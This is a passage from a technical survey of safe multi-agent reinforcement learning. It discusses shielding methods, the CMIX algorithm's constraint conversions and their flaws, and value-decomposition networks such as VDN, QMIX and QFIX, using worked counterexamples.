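The proof requires an abstraction that is exact for the shield's purposes. Each agent must also work out its own list from the name of the current contract and what it has observed so far. If an agent's list depends on something only its teammate can see, the agent can't apply the contract without communication.

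Adalat and colleagues then address the problem of the arbitrary choice. Before learning starts, a program searches through many candidate contracts and stores the certified ones in a library. During learning, a *bandit* algorithm, which is a method for choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, tries them out. The agents train under one contract for a block of 5 or 10 episodes, and the algorithm records their average return. Once it has tried every contract, it picks the contract C with the highest value of

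μ_C + β √( log(1 + N) / N_C )

Here μ_C is the average return under C, N_C is the number of blocks trained under it, N is the total number of blocks (or 1, if that is larger), and β sets how much the algorithm favours contracts it has rarely tried. Older blocks count for less, because the agents' policies keep improving. In the two-by-two example, returns would be near 10 under one contract and at most 4 under the other, so the algorithm would mostly choose the first. The search stays safe because every contract in the library has a certificate and the team switches only between episodes.

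Adalat and colleagues also prove that if some contract in the library permits an optimal safe policy, then the best policy available under the library is optimal. This does little more than restate its condition. It doesn't show that the library contains such a contract or that the bandit algorithm finds it, as they acknowledge.

The contracts were tested on six tasks, including Pressure Plate, in which two robots hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs to a goal. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. Cautious lists of allowed actions keep the runner out of the doorways because a holder might leave its plate. The contract requires the holders to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner can go through.

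Contract shields led to higher rewards than cautious shields in the tasks where cautious shields existed, and the rewards approached those of a centrally controlled, shielded team. No cautious shield existed for two tasks, a warehouse and a routing puzzle. Apart from the time needed to build the library, the contracts added almost no training time.

The experiments provide weaker evidence for the bandit algorithm than for the contracts. The search considered up to 12,001 candidates per task and certified between 1 and 390. But no task had more than two certified contracts stricter than the global rule, and the warehouse task had none. In Pressure Plate, only one contract was certified, so the algorithm had no alternatives to choose from.

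None of the 15 algorithms in the comparison used the split shields of Melcer, Amato and Tripakis or promises in a fixed order, so the results show that contracts are better than the most cautious lists, but not that they are better than the other two methods. Each setting had only three runs, and no task had more than three learning agents. The certification covers the joint state of the whole team, so the computation it needs grows quickly with team size. For a long line of cars, promises in a fixed order are more practical, if someone can write them.

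### When the agents see different things

Split shields require all agents to infer the same safety-relevant observation. Two robots with short-range cameras cannot do this, because each knows its own position but often not the other's. Melcer and colleagues designed their 2024 method for such cases.

The method again starts from a central shield and chooses a safe rectangle for each state. An agent that can't tell several states apart has to use the same list of allowed actions in all of them, so its list for an observation can contain only actions on its lists for every state that fits the observation. If there are none, the agent has no safe action, and that choice of rectangles fails.

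For example, suppose two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, and only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the rectangles fix agent 1's action at 0, agent 2 needs 0 in one state and 1 in the other, so its list is empty. If they fix agent 2's action at 0 instead, agent 1 can adapt and the team is safe.

Trying every combination of rectangles is impractical in larger environments, since two options in each of 30 states already give more than a billion combinations. Melcer and colleagues translate the problem into a logical formula and give it to a *SAT solver*, a program that searches efficiently for values that make the formula true. Any solution it finds gives provably safe shields, but a safe set of shields might exist even if it finds none, for example one that uses more memory. The general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm that always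 finishes can find a shield in every case where one exists.

In one test on the grid maps, two agents could see each other only within two cells. Without shields, they broke the safety rule 113.4 times in 100 episodes. The 2022 method could not be used in this test, but with shields from the new method, the agents had no violations.

In a harder test, the agents had to move at every step and could see only adjacent cells. They could see farther by switching on a flashlight, which then needed time to recharge. The table gives the discounted returns on a 6 × 6 grid, with violations per 100 episodes in brackets for the unshielded agents.

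| Recharge time | Local shields, no memory | Local shields, one step of memory | Central shield | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |

The longer the agents went without seeing each other, the more reward they lost under the local shields. Memory helped because an agent that had just seen its teammate could rule out places the teammate hadn't had time to reach. The central shield avoided most of the loss, but it relied on information that these agents don't have.

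In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Yang and Yoshida (2026) give memory a larger role. In their extreme case, the agents are blind, so they observe the same thing at every step. At the doorway, a blind robot without memory would have the same list of allowed actions at every step, so at least one robot could never enter. If the robots can count steps, they can follow a timetable in which robot 1 goes through first and robot 2 enters three steps later.

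The designer writes such a plan as a short program, with branches and loops, that states which joint states are safe to enter next. A compiler turns the program into a central shield and then into one small machine per agent. Each machine tracks every situation consistent with its agent's observations, much like the belief support of a single agent, and allows only actions that are safe in all of them.

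Yang and Yoshida tested the shields with agents that acted at random. On a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles and three agents, 96.9% of unshielded runs ended in a collision, and no shielded runs did. However, when each agent could see one cell around it, the more permissive shield left agents without a safe action in 41.4% of runs, and all agents reached their targets in only 25.6%. When they could see two cells, these figures were 2.2% and 53.3%. A more cautious shield always left agents a safe action, but it mostly kept them in place, and they reached their targets in less than 1% of runs.

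The collision rule also covered only two agents ending up in the same cell, so agents could swap places without breaking it. The paper does not state a general theorem that the compiler always produces safe shields. Instead, it uses the program PRISM to calculate the highest and lowest probability of a violation for a particular shield, over all possible policies. In the example with blind agents, both were zero. For that case this is as good as a proof, provided the model is right, but each new shield needs its own check.

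### Learning the shield itself

All of these methods need a model of the environment and a safety rule. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2025) drops both requirements. Its agents learn a shield by trial and error, and constraints on the shield's architecture give it some of the properties of a computed shield. The method is for cooperative teams in which every agent sees the full state, so it doesn't solve the problem of short-range cameras.

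Without a model, no algorithm can check every possible outcome of an action, so the induction behind the other shields cannot be used. In *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments*, a summary of his doctoral research, Melcer therefore claims to prevent violations completely only where a model is available. Where there is no model, he aims to make the agents as safe as possible. At the doorway, the robots would probably have to collide, or come close to it, before the shield learned to keep them apart.

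## How CMIX turns peak and average constraints into one problem

CMIX has no model of the environment, so it can't rule out an unsafe joint action before the team tries it. Liu and colleagues therefore build the constraints into the objective the team learns to maximise.

They start from a Dec-POMDP with J peak constraints and K average constraints, and look for the joint policy that solves this problem:

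maximise E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t)]

subject to c_j(s_t, a_t) ≥ 0 at every t, for j = 1, …, J

and E[Σ γ^t r_k(s_t, a_t)] ≥ 0, for k = 1, …, K

The team should maximise its reward while keeping every per-step and long-run margin at zero or above. Three conversions reduce this problem to maximising a single quantity.

### From a maximum to a target

The first conversion replaces "as much as possible" with "at least δ", where δ is a target return:

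E[Σ γ^t (r(s_t, a_t) − δ(1 − γ))] ≥ 0

Over an endless run, the subtracted amounts add up to δ after discounting, so the left-hand side is the expected return minus the target δ. With γ = 0.9 and a target of 60, the program subtracts 6 from the reward at every step. The objective is now one more average constraint, and the problem is to determine whether any policy meets all K + 1 of them. The highest δ for which such a policy exists is the best return that the constraints allow.

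This idea comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal, 2021). An earlier version, *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2019), states and proves the theorems. It finds δ by bisection, raising the target when some policy meets it and lowering it when none does.

Suppose the left-hand robot at the doorway can go at once, with a return of 70.19 and an energy margin of −2, or wait one step, with a return of 62.17 and an energy margin of 1. With a target return of 60, waiting meets both constraints. With a target of 65, neither option nor any mixture of the two meets both. With a target between 62.17 and 64.84, only a mixture does. For example, if the robot goes at once in a third of its runs and waits in the rest, its average return is 64.84 and its average energy margin is exactly 0.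 Under average constraints, the best policy may therefore have to be random.

### From peak limits to penalties

The second conversion adds a penalty to the reward and to the signal r_k of every average constraint:

p(s,a) = Σ_j min over λ_j ≥ 0 of λ_j c_j(s,a)

If the team respects limit j, c_j is at least 0, so the minimum is at λ_j = 0 and the term is 0. If the team breaks the limit, c_j is negative and the term falls without bound as λ_j grows, so the penalty is minus infinity. A policy that breaks a peak constraint with any positive probability therefore violates all the average constraints too.

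No program can learn from infinite rewards, so CMIX uses a constant C instead:

p̂(s,a) = −C × (number of peak constraints violated)

Liu and colleagues' only condition on C is that it should bound the variance of the reward functions. The penalty doesn't depend on the size of the violation, so a robot whose motor is limited to 3 units of energy loses C whether it draws 3.1 or 10.

### Raising the lowest margin

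The third conversion looks for the policy whose worst margin is highest:

max over π of min over o of E[Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t, o)]

Here o = 0 stands for the target return and o = 1, …, K for the original average constraints, and each r(s,a,o) includes the penalty. A policy that meets every constraint has a worst margin of at least 0, so if the highest worst margin is negative, no policy meets them all. Gattami and colleagues state this as a theorem, and their proof adds little to this argument.

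The problem can be described as a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an opponent chooses one constraint for the whole run, always the one the agent does worst on. Consider an example with one state and two actions. The first action gives +1 on the first constraint and −1 on the second, and the second action gives the reverse. Either action alone fails one constraint, so the agent has to choose each with probability 0.5.

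To learn such a policy, CMIX estimates K + 1 action-values for each joint action instead of one. They should satisfy

Q(s,a,o) = r(s,a,o) + γ E[Q(s′, π(s′), o)]

π(s) = arg max over π of min over o of E[Q(s, π(s), o)]

The first line relates each action-value to the next in the usual way. The second line gives, for each state, the action probabilities that maximize the worst margin from that state on. This differs from the problem above, which compares whole runs from the start. The team also needs mixing networks so that each agent can make its part of the choice alone.

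### A target that moves

Bisection requires a full training run for each target. Gattami and colleagues tested it on a queue of up to five customers, with limits on two costs. They trained for 100,000 steps at each of six targets between 9.5 and 9.7, and placed the best achievable value between 9.55 and 9.625. An exact calculation with the true model gave 9.62.

Liu and colleagues avoid the repeated runs by updating the target at every step:

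δ_t = w δ_{t−1} + (1 − w) r(s_t, a_t) / (1 − γ)

where w, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the target moves. The target follows the team's recent average reward, scaled up to an endless run.

The CMIX paper says it is easy to prove that if δ equals the best achievable return, any policy that meets all the constraints is optimal. This is correct, since such a policy stays within the original limits and earns at least that return. The paper also claims, without proof, that the moving target lets the algorithm learn this δ by itself.

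If the target δ tracks the team's current return, its margin stays near 0. While the energy margin is positive, the target has the lowest margin, so the team should learn to earn more, and the target rises with the return. Once the energy margin falls below 0, it becomes the lowest, and the team should learn to save energy. If the process settles, it should settle near the best return that the energy limit allows. But the policy and the target change together, so the process might keep oscillating instead.

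Another problem is that an average reward differs from a discounted return. On the best route through the doorway, the robot earns −1 three times and then 100, an average of 24.25 per step. A target that settles at this average has a discounted value of 242.5, but the best return is 70.19. If the run ends at the fourth step, subtracting 24.25 from each reward gives the best route a margin of about −13.2. This is lower than an energy margin of −5, so the rule would keep prioritizing reward while the robot exceeded its energy allowance.

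The two measures agree when every step earns the same reward. This is nearly true in one of the two tasks that Liu and colleagues test, where each step earns a reward of −1 until the agents arrive and progress adds only a small extra reward. The measures are more likely to disagree in tasks with one large reward at the end.

### What one violation costs

Liu and colleagues call the problem with penalties equivalent to the original one. This is true when the penalty is infinite, but the following calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that the two problems are not equivalent when the penalty is the constant C. Suppose γ = 0.9, C = 10, and a policy's worst margin would be 2 without penalties. If the robot enters a forbidden cell at step 20, the penalty lowers the margin by 10 × 0.9^20, or about 1.22. The margin is still 0.78, so every average constraint looks satisfied even though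 the robot has broken a peak constraint.

The same violation would make the margin negative only if it happened at step 15 or earlier, counting from step 0. A robot that broke the limit at every step from step 38 on would reduce its margin by only about 1.82 and still pass. A robot that broke the limit once, at the first step, in 19% of its runs would also pass, because the margin is an expectation.

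A larger C only postpones the problem. C would have to exceed about 75,000 for a single violation at step 100 to be detectable, and no constant is large enough for every step. Large penalties also disturb learning. With C = 75,000, a 1% chance of an accidental violation changes a value estimate by 750, far more than any reward at the doorway.

The penalty gets offset because it is added to other rewards. A designer could instead give violations their own average constraint, with a signal of −1 for each broken limit and 0 otherwise. As with a collision allowance of exactly zero, the constraint then holds only if violations have probability zero. One violation at step 20 would leave a margin of −0.12, which is small but correctly negative. However, the worst margin could never rise above 0, and a learner with noisy estimates may not be able to distinguish 0 from −0.12.

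Even if a violation passes the test, it may not benefit the team. The penalty lowers every margin, so a violation helps only if it raises the worst margin by more than the penalty lowers it. In the example, the violating policy has a worst margin of 0.78. Under the max-min objective, it is worse than the best policy without a violation if that policy has a worst margin of 1, but better if that policy has only 0.5, even though a policy that meets every constraint exists. The outcome depends on whether C exceeds the gains, and delaying a violation doesn't make it more attractive, because discounting shrinks the later gains at least as much as the penalty.

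Gattami (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning of Markov Decision Processes with Peak Constraints*, derives a large enough penalty C for a single agent with no average constraints. All rewards are positive and at most c, and a step that breaks a limit earns −C instead, with C = cγ/(1 − γ). For c = 1 and γ = 0.9, C is 9. After a violation, the agent can earn at most 1 per step, and these future rewards are worth at most 9 when discounted to the time of the violation. A violating action is therefore worth at most 0, while a policy that respects every limit has a positive value.

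The theorem assumes that the process is *unichain*, which Gattami defines to mean that every state is reachable from every other under every policy. This rules out states without a permitted action, because every policy would eventually visit them and so violate the constraints. Without the unichain assumption, the penalty can be too small. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 and leads to a state where a violation is unavoidable, after which the agent earns 1 per step forever. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 9, the return is 1 − 0.9 × 9 + 0.81 × 10 = 1. A safe alternative that earns 0.05 per step has a return of 0.5, so the agent chooses the path with the violation.

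Momentum creates such states, as when the cart is moving too fast to stop before the wall. The grid worlds are not unichain either, because a robot that always stays in place never reaches another cell.

In *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for MDPs with Peak Constraints*, Bai, Aggarwal and Gattami (2020) drop discounting and use episodes of H steps, so a late violation counts as much as an early one. They prove that, after enough episodes, their version of Q-learning very probably finds a policy whose lost reward and total expected violation are each at most ε. The penalty weight grows with episode length and the required precision. With one constraint, 20 steps and ε = 0.1, it is at least 16,000, although rewards lie between 0 and 1. The number of episodes in the guarantee grows with H^6, so doubling H multiplies that number by 64.

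Neither theorem covers CMIX, because both concern an agent that maximises one penalised sum, whereas CMIX puts the penalty into several sums and requires each to be at least zero.

### A fresh choice in each state

The rule that CMIX uses in each state can also break an average constraint when there are no peak constraints. Liu and colleagues do not discuss the following example, but it applies their rule as written. Two requirements each need a total of at least 0 over two steps, without discounting. The first step is forced and gives 3 for the first requirement and −1 for the second, written (+3, −1). The team then chooses between x and y.

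| Choice | Second step | Worst from here on | Total for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (−2, +2) | −2 | (1, 1) |
| y | (+0.5, +0.5) | +0.5 | (3.5, −0.5) |

The rule counts only what is still to come, so it picks y, and any random mixture of y with x would score worse under the rule. The run ends with −0.5 on the second requirement, which violates it. Choosing x would have met both requirements with 1 to spare. Discounting with γ = 0.9 doesn't change the outcome, since y then totals (3.45, −0.55) and x totals (1.2, 0.8).

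This can't happen with a single reward, because what the team has earned so far adds the same amount to every option and leaves their ranking unchanged. The past matters when the objective is a minimum over several sums, because it affects which sum ends up smallest. Here the team has 3 to spare on the first requirement and is 1 short on the second, but the action-values include neither number.

### What the source of the rule proves

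Gattami and colleagues use the same rule for a single agent that sees the full state. Their theorem for discounted rewards states that the learned action-values converge to a solution of the two equations, and that the resulting policy solves the constrained problem from every starting state. The theorem assumes that some policy meets the constraints, the rewards are bounded by a known constant, and the process is unichain.

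An appendix gives an argument for the convergence. The second claim needs a separate argument, because the equations maximize the worst margin separately in each state, while the constraints apply to the whole run. The only support in the proof is the statement that the policy achieves the value of the whole game "by definition".

The two-step example becomes a counterexample if γ = 0.6 and the second step leads back to the first, so that the team alternates between the two states forever. This loop makes the example unichain, as the theorem requires. The equations then have exactly one solution, in which the team chooses x with probability 0.6. Both margins are 1.25 when measured from the second state, but they are 3.75 and −0.25 when measured from the first, so a team that starts in the first state violates the second requirement. Choosing x with probability 0.85 would keep both margins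 positive from either state, so the problem has a solution, but the rule doesn't find one. The theorem's second claim is therefore false as stated.

The discount factor matters in this loop. With γ = 0.9, the rule chooses x with probability 0.9, and the margins are (5, 5) from the second state and (7.5, 3.5) from the first. A single past step matters less when the distant future counts for a lot. This may partly explain why such rules often work in practice, but in the queue test the rule came close to the exact optimum even with γ = 0.5. Whether the rule fails depends on how unevenly a task's gains and losses are spread over time.

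### Keeping account of what has been spent

The difficulty predates CMIX. Ordinary dynamic programming relies on *Bellman's principle*, that the best policy from the start is also the best from every state it reaches. The principle can fail under a constraint, as in an example that Haviv published in 1996 and that Chong, Miller and Adaska analyse in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011).

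The agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, in expectation. With probability 0.5, it lands in a region where it has no choice and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise, it reaches a state where it can choose action a, which pays $10 per step, or action b, which pays $20 per step but puts it in bad states 10% of the time. An agent that starts in this state should choose b. An agent that starts before the random split has to choose a, because b would bring its expected time in bad states to 15%.

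Chong and colleagues restore the principle by changing the constraint along the way. The policy with action a is still the best in the later state if the limit there is the remaining 5%. The same correction works in the two-step example. After the first step, the remaining requirements are at least −3 and at least +1. Option x meets both, but y fails the second.

They doubt that this would satisfy Haviv, who thought that this form of constraint was itself the problem, because the agent must give up $10 per step for a region it already knows it has avoided. That objection is reasonable if the limit is supposed to protect the agent in each run. If the limit is an average over a fleet of robots, it makes sense for the lucky ones to compensate for the unlucky.

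A constrained problem may have no single policy that is best from every state. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state example in which the best policy depends on the probability of starting in each state. A rule that chooses each action as if the run started in the current state doesn't account for this dependence.

A second remedy adds to the state a record of how much of its safety budget the agent has used. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) adds the amount of damage the agent may still suffer, and argues that the agent then needs no other memory of its past. *Saute RL* (2022) and *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) track the remaining safety budget. The latter divides by γ when updating it, as Wachi and colleagues do for their budget η. In the two-step example,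 the state would record (+3, −1) after the first step. A rule that compares whole totals would then compare (1, 1) for x with (3.5, −0.5) for y, and choose x.

This remedy changes the problem slightly, because the agent must stay within its budget on every run, while an average constraint limits only the expectation. *Saute RL* also assumes that costs are never negative, so a budget can't recover once the agent has exceeded it. In CMIX, the signals r_k can have either sign, so a team whose total is below zero halfway through a run may still finish above zero. A rule that stopped the team at that point would be too strict.

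*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) notes that its method extends to several constraints by using a vector with one budget per type of cost. Storing ten levels for each of three budgets multiplies the number of states to learn about by 1,000. For constraints on the running total that must hold at every step, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) lists work that proves how hard the problem is and work that extends the approach to Markov games.

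A third approach keeps the max-min goal but gives each requirement a weight that applies throughout the run. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) alternates between learning values for the weighted sum of the rewards and adjusting the weights. It shows that this joint problem is equivalent to the max-min problem with an added bonus for randomness in the policy. In the two-step example, weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give x a value of 1 and y a value of 0.5, so the team chooses x. The weighted sum is an ordinary reward, so rewards already collected no longer affect the ranking. The weights are closely related to the multipliers in Lagrangian methods.

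For a team that acts without communicating, weights have a practical advantage over budgets because they are needed only during training. The energy a warehouse team has left depends on what every robot has drawn, but a CMIX agent sees only its own observations, so it could not know the team's remaining budget while working.

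## How CMIX splits the constrained problem among the agents

After the three conversions, the team has K + 1 margins and has to raise the lowest one. Each CMIX agent acts on its own observations, so it needs its own estimates, whereas a central controller could compare joint actions directly. CMIX gets the agents' estimates through *value decomposition*, which builds the team's estimated return from one estimate per agent.

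### Adding up the agents' values

The simplest way to combine the estimates is to add them. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced this method, known as VDN:

Q_tot(a) = Q_1(a_1) + Q_2(a_2) + … + Q_N(a_N)

Here Q_i(a_i) is agent i's value for its own action, given what it has observed. The agents share one reward, so the program compares only the sum of these values with the rewards that follow, and the error adjusts every agent's network through that sum. Only the sum therefore estimates a return, and each Q_i is a *utility*, which ranks agent i's actions.

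If each agent picks the action that maximizes its own utility, every term of the sum is as large as possible, so the total is too. The agents find the joint action they estimate to be best without communicating.

Sunehag and colleagues designed VDN partly to avoid "lazy" agents. When they trained one central learner to control two agents, it sometimes learned a useful policy for one and left the other idle, because the second agent's exploration disrupted the first and lowered the team's reward. In their two-player maze tasks, VDN did much better than both central and independent learners.

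A sum can't describe every task, though. *QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a two-step game. Agent 1 first chooses between two payoff tables. In the first, the team earns 7 whatever it does next. In the second, it earns 8 if both agents choose B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The sum that best fits the second table values both agents choosing B at only 6.5, so VDN chooses the first table and earns 7. QMIX learned the correct value and earned 8.

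QMIX replaces the sum with a *mixing network* f:

Q_tot = f(Q_1, …, Q_N; s), where f never falls when one of the Q_i rises

A function with this property is *monotonic*, and the property lets each agent choose its action alone. Switching agent 1's action in any joint action to the one with the highest Q_1 raises Q_1 or leaves it the same, so Q_tot can't fall. The same is true for each of the other agents, so no joint action has a higher Q_tot than the one in which every agent takes the action with its own highest value. For ten robots with five actions each, the search needs 50 individual values instead of 9,765,625 joint ones.

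QMIX keeps f monotonic by using only non-negative weights in the mixing network. *From Debate to Equilibrium* (2025) proves layer by layer that, with these weights, raising any Q_i never lowers the network's output. A separate network, the *hypernetwork*, computes the weights from the true state s, taking absolute values so that none is negative. The mixing network is used only in training, so the agents don't need to know s when they act.

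QMIX did best overall in tests on battles in the video game StarCraft II, and its lead over VDN was largest when the team contained several types of unit. It is still used, for instance as the basis of *SACHI* (2026).

### What a monotonic network cannot represent

With a monotonic network, an agent's ranking of its actions can't depend on what the others do in the same step. At the doorway it has to, because entering is good for a robot if the other waits and bad if the other enters.

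The table uses the team's rewards from the two-by-two shielding example and adds −30 for both robots entering. It also gives the closest fit that a sum and a monotonic function can each achieve, measured by squared error over all four joint actions.

| Robot 1, robot 2 | True value | Best sum | Best monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| enter, wait | 10 | −1 | 5 |
| wait, enter | 4 | −7 | 4 |
| wait, wait | 0 | 11 | 5 |
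| enter, enter | −30 | −19 | −30 |

The monotonic fit is much closer, but the robots still make the wrong choice. To represent the −30, the fit has to give robot 1 a higher utility for waiting. The value of (wait, wait) then can't be lower than that of (enter, wait), so the fit assigns 5 to both. Robot 2 also prefers to wait, so both robots wait and the team earns 0.

Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Weighted QMIX* that QMIX can fail in this way even with exact values and full exploration. They suggest giving more weight to errors on the best joint action, and they present a theorem that this always recovers the right choice if the other weights are small enough. The doorway is a counterexample. With a weight of 0.01 on the other three joint actions, the best fit in which both robots prefer to wait has an error of about 0.99, and the best fit with the right preferences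 has an error of 5.78. Smaller weights shrink both errors in about the same proportion, so the fit with the wrong preferences still has the lower error.

Two studies from 2025 address this limit in different ways. In *Fixing Incomplete Value Function Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Baisero, Liu and colleagues start from the observation that monotonicity is stricter than necessary. Agents can choose their actions independently whenever the actions each rates highest together form the team's best joint action, regardless of how the other joint actions rank. This match between individual and team choices is called *individual-global max*.

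QFIX measures how far each agent's utility falls short of its own best. It combines the shortfalls, multiplies the total by a positive weight that may depend on the whole joint action, and subtracts the product from a baseline. In the doorway example, the baseline is 10, robot 1 falls short by 1 if it waits, and robot 2 falls short by 1 if it enters. A weight of 10 for (wait, wait) then gives 10 − 10 × 1 = 0, a weight of 40 for (enter, enter) gives 10 − 40 × 1 = −30, and a weight of 3 for (wait, enter) gives 10 − 3 × 2 = 4. All four values are exact, and the robots choose (enter, wait), which has no shortfall and keeps the baseline value of 10.

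In nine StarCraft scenarios with five runs each, QFIX raised VDN and QMIX to about the level of QPLEX, an earlier method that also covers every case. QFIX also learned more stably. In one scenario, its smallest version needed about 20,000 parameters for mixing, while QPLEX needed 135,000.

Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, remove the restriction on the weights. They prove that if the agents mostly take the actions they value most, learning moves away from solutions in which their choices don't match the team's best joint action. The proof covers only tasks with a single state and known payoffs. In one such game, the team earns 12 if both agents choose A, −12 if only one does and 0 otherwise. The unrestricted network learned all the payoffs, while QMIX valued the best joint action at −12.

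QMIX's monotonic representation alone doesn't explain that failure. A monotonic function could assign 12 to (A,A) and −6 to every other joint action, which would have half the squared error of QMIX's estimates if all joint actions were weighted equally. QMIX probably missed this solution because its agents rarely tried (A,A) once they began avoiding A.

Hu and colleagues also report better results than QMIX on StarCraft and football tasks. In those tests, their agents had a curiosity reward and a different update rule, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing the restriction. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had found that a monotonic restriction helped in a related method.

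Liu and colleagues use the same non-negative weights in CMIX as in QMIX, so CMIX keeps the monotonicity restriction. *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) incorrectly lists it among methods that relax monotonicity.

### One estimate for each agent and constraint

A CMIX agent has K + 1 utilities for each action, one for the target return and one for each average constraint. With a single energy limit, a doorway robot with five actions has ten. Q_i^o is agent i's utility for requirement o, and a mixing function f_o combines the agents' utilities into the team's margin for that requirement:

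Q_tot^o = f_o(Q_1^o, …, Q_N^o; s)

Liu and colleagues test two versions. CMIX-M has a separate mixing network for each requirement, while CMIX-S uses one network for all of them. Suppose two robots carry a plank, and the reward depends on the weaker robot while energy use is summed over both. CMIX-M can learn a different network for each pattern, whereas CMIX-S has to cover both with a single network but has fewer parameters to train.

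To act, each agent solves a max-min problem of its own:

π_i = arg max over π_i of min over o of E[Q_i^o]

The agent looks for the action, or mixture of actions, whose worst utility is highest, using only its own current observation. Unlike QMIX agents, whose networks carry information from one step to the next, a robot running CMIX has no record of a partner that has just gone behind a shelf.

At each training step, every agent observes, solves its max-min problem and draws an action from the result, or picks a random one with probability ε. The team acts, and the program stores the state, the joint action, the reward, the signals r_k and the next state. It then draws a batch of stored steps and compares each of the K + 1 team margins with a target:

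y_o = r(s,a,o) + γ E[Q_tot^o(s′, π(s′))]

Here r(s,a,o) includes the penalty for broken peak limits and, for o = 0, the moving target δ. An older copy of the networks supplies the values for s′, which makes the training targets steadier. The program adjusts all the networks to reduce the sum of the squared differences over the requirements.

The expectation in y_o is hard to calculate for large teams. If 60 agents each randomise between two actions, there are about 10^18 joint actions to average over, and there is no shortcut when the mixing function is nonlinear. The program must sample or approximate, but Liu and colleagues don't say how.

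### When the agents' worst cases differ

Monotonicity lets the agents maximise a single quantity by acting separately, but this doesn't work for maximising the lowest of several quantities, because the requirement that is worst for one agent may not be the worst for the team.

In an example with two requirements and additive mixing, agent 1 chooses between x = (4, −1) and y = (1, 1), and agent 2 chooses between u = (−1, 4) and v = (1, 1), where each pair gives the utilities for the two requirements. Agent 1's worst utility is −1 for x and 1 for y, so it chooses y, and no mixture of x and y does better. Agent 2 chooses v for the same reason.

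| Joint action | Team margins | Worst margin | Sum of the agents' worst utilities | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, u | (3, 3) | 3 | −2 | 25 |
| x, v | (5, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y, u | (0, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y, v | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The agents end up with a worst margin of 2, although x and u together would give 3. Each of these actions makes up for the other's weakness, but an agent that looks only at its own utilities can't take this into account.

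The mistake can also make the team break a constraint it could have met. If the mixing functions subtract 2.5 from both sums, the agents still choose y and v, and both margins are −0.5. If they chose x and u, both margins would be 0.5.

The error in the last two columns always has the same direction. For a given joint action, let m_i be agent i's lowest utility across the requirements. Every Q_i^o is at least m_i, and f_o is monotonic, so

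f_o(Q_1^o, …, Q_N^o) ≥ f_o(m_1, …, m_N) for every o

Let g(m_1, …, m_N) be the lowest of the values f_o(m_1, …, m_N) over all o. The right-hand side is at least g for every o, so the lowest value on the left is too:

min over o of f_o(Q_1^o, …, Q_N^o) ≥ g(m_1, …, m_N)

The left side is the team's worst margin, which CMIX should maximise. When each agent picks the action with its highest m_i, the agents maximise the right side instead. The right side can be lower than the left but never higher, so if it is at least 0, the joint action meets every requirement according to the estimates. The derivation requires monotonic mixing, so it would not apply to the unrestricted networks of Hu and colleagues.

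### Inside or outside the expectation

The inequality compares the two sides for one joint action at a time, but the agents may randomise, and then the order of the minimum and the expectation matters. Liu and colleagues put the minimum outside the expectation in the rule that each agent follows, but inside it in the next equation, which is supposed to describe what the agents jointly maximise.

The two equations describe different problems. The earlier agent had to mix two actions, worth (1, −1) and (−1, 1), in equal proportions. With the minimum outside the expectation, that mixture is worth 0. With the minimum inside, each action and every mixture is worth −1, so the agent has no reason to randomise.

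With the minimum outside, the agents' values can also be too high. Suppose two such agents both randomise, and the mixing function returns the lower of its two inputs. Each agent's worst expected utility is 0, so the mixed value is also 0. But for either requirement, both agents contribute 1 only a quarter of the time, and otherwise the lower input is −1. The team's expected margin is therefore 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 for each requirement. With a value of 0, the team would appear to meet both requirements when it meets neither. This can't happen with additive mixing, because the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations.

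### What the gap loss does

To bring the two sides of the inequality together, Liu and colleagues add a *gap loss* to the training objective:

L_gap = ( min over o of f_o(Q_1^o, …, Q_N^o) − g(m_1, …, m_N) )²

The total loss is the squared error of the team margins plus β L_gap, where β is a weight. In CMIX-S all the f_o are the same function f, so g is f.

In the example, the gap loss is 25 for (x,u) and 0 for (y,v), even though all the estimates are correct. It therefore penalises correct estimates of the better joint action but not of the worse one. Whether this penalty helps depends on how the program reduces the gap. Liu and colleagues don't analyse this, but the example is small enough to work out by hand.

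The program can reduce the gap without losing accuracy, because only the team totals are meaningful. It can subtract 5 from agent 1's utilities for the first requirement and add 5 to agent 2's, which gives x = (−1, −1), y = (−4, 1), u = (4, 4) and v = (6, 1). The team margins in the table don't change, but agent 1 now prefers x and agent 2 prefers u. This removes the gap at (x,u), and the agents make the best choice.

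However, (y,v) now has a gap of 5. A shift of t between 0 and 5 leaves a gap of 5 − t at (x,u) and t at (y,v). Each agent chooses its part of the better pair with probability t/5. No shift removes both gaps, so the result depends on which pair appears more often in the stored steps.

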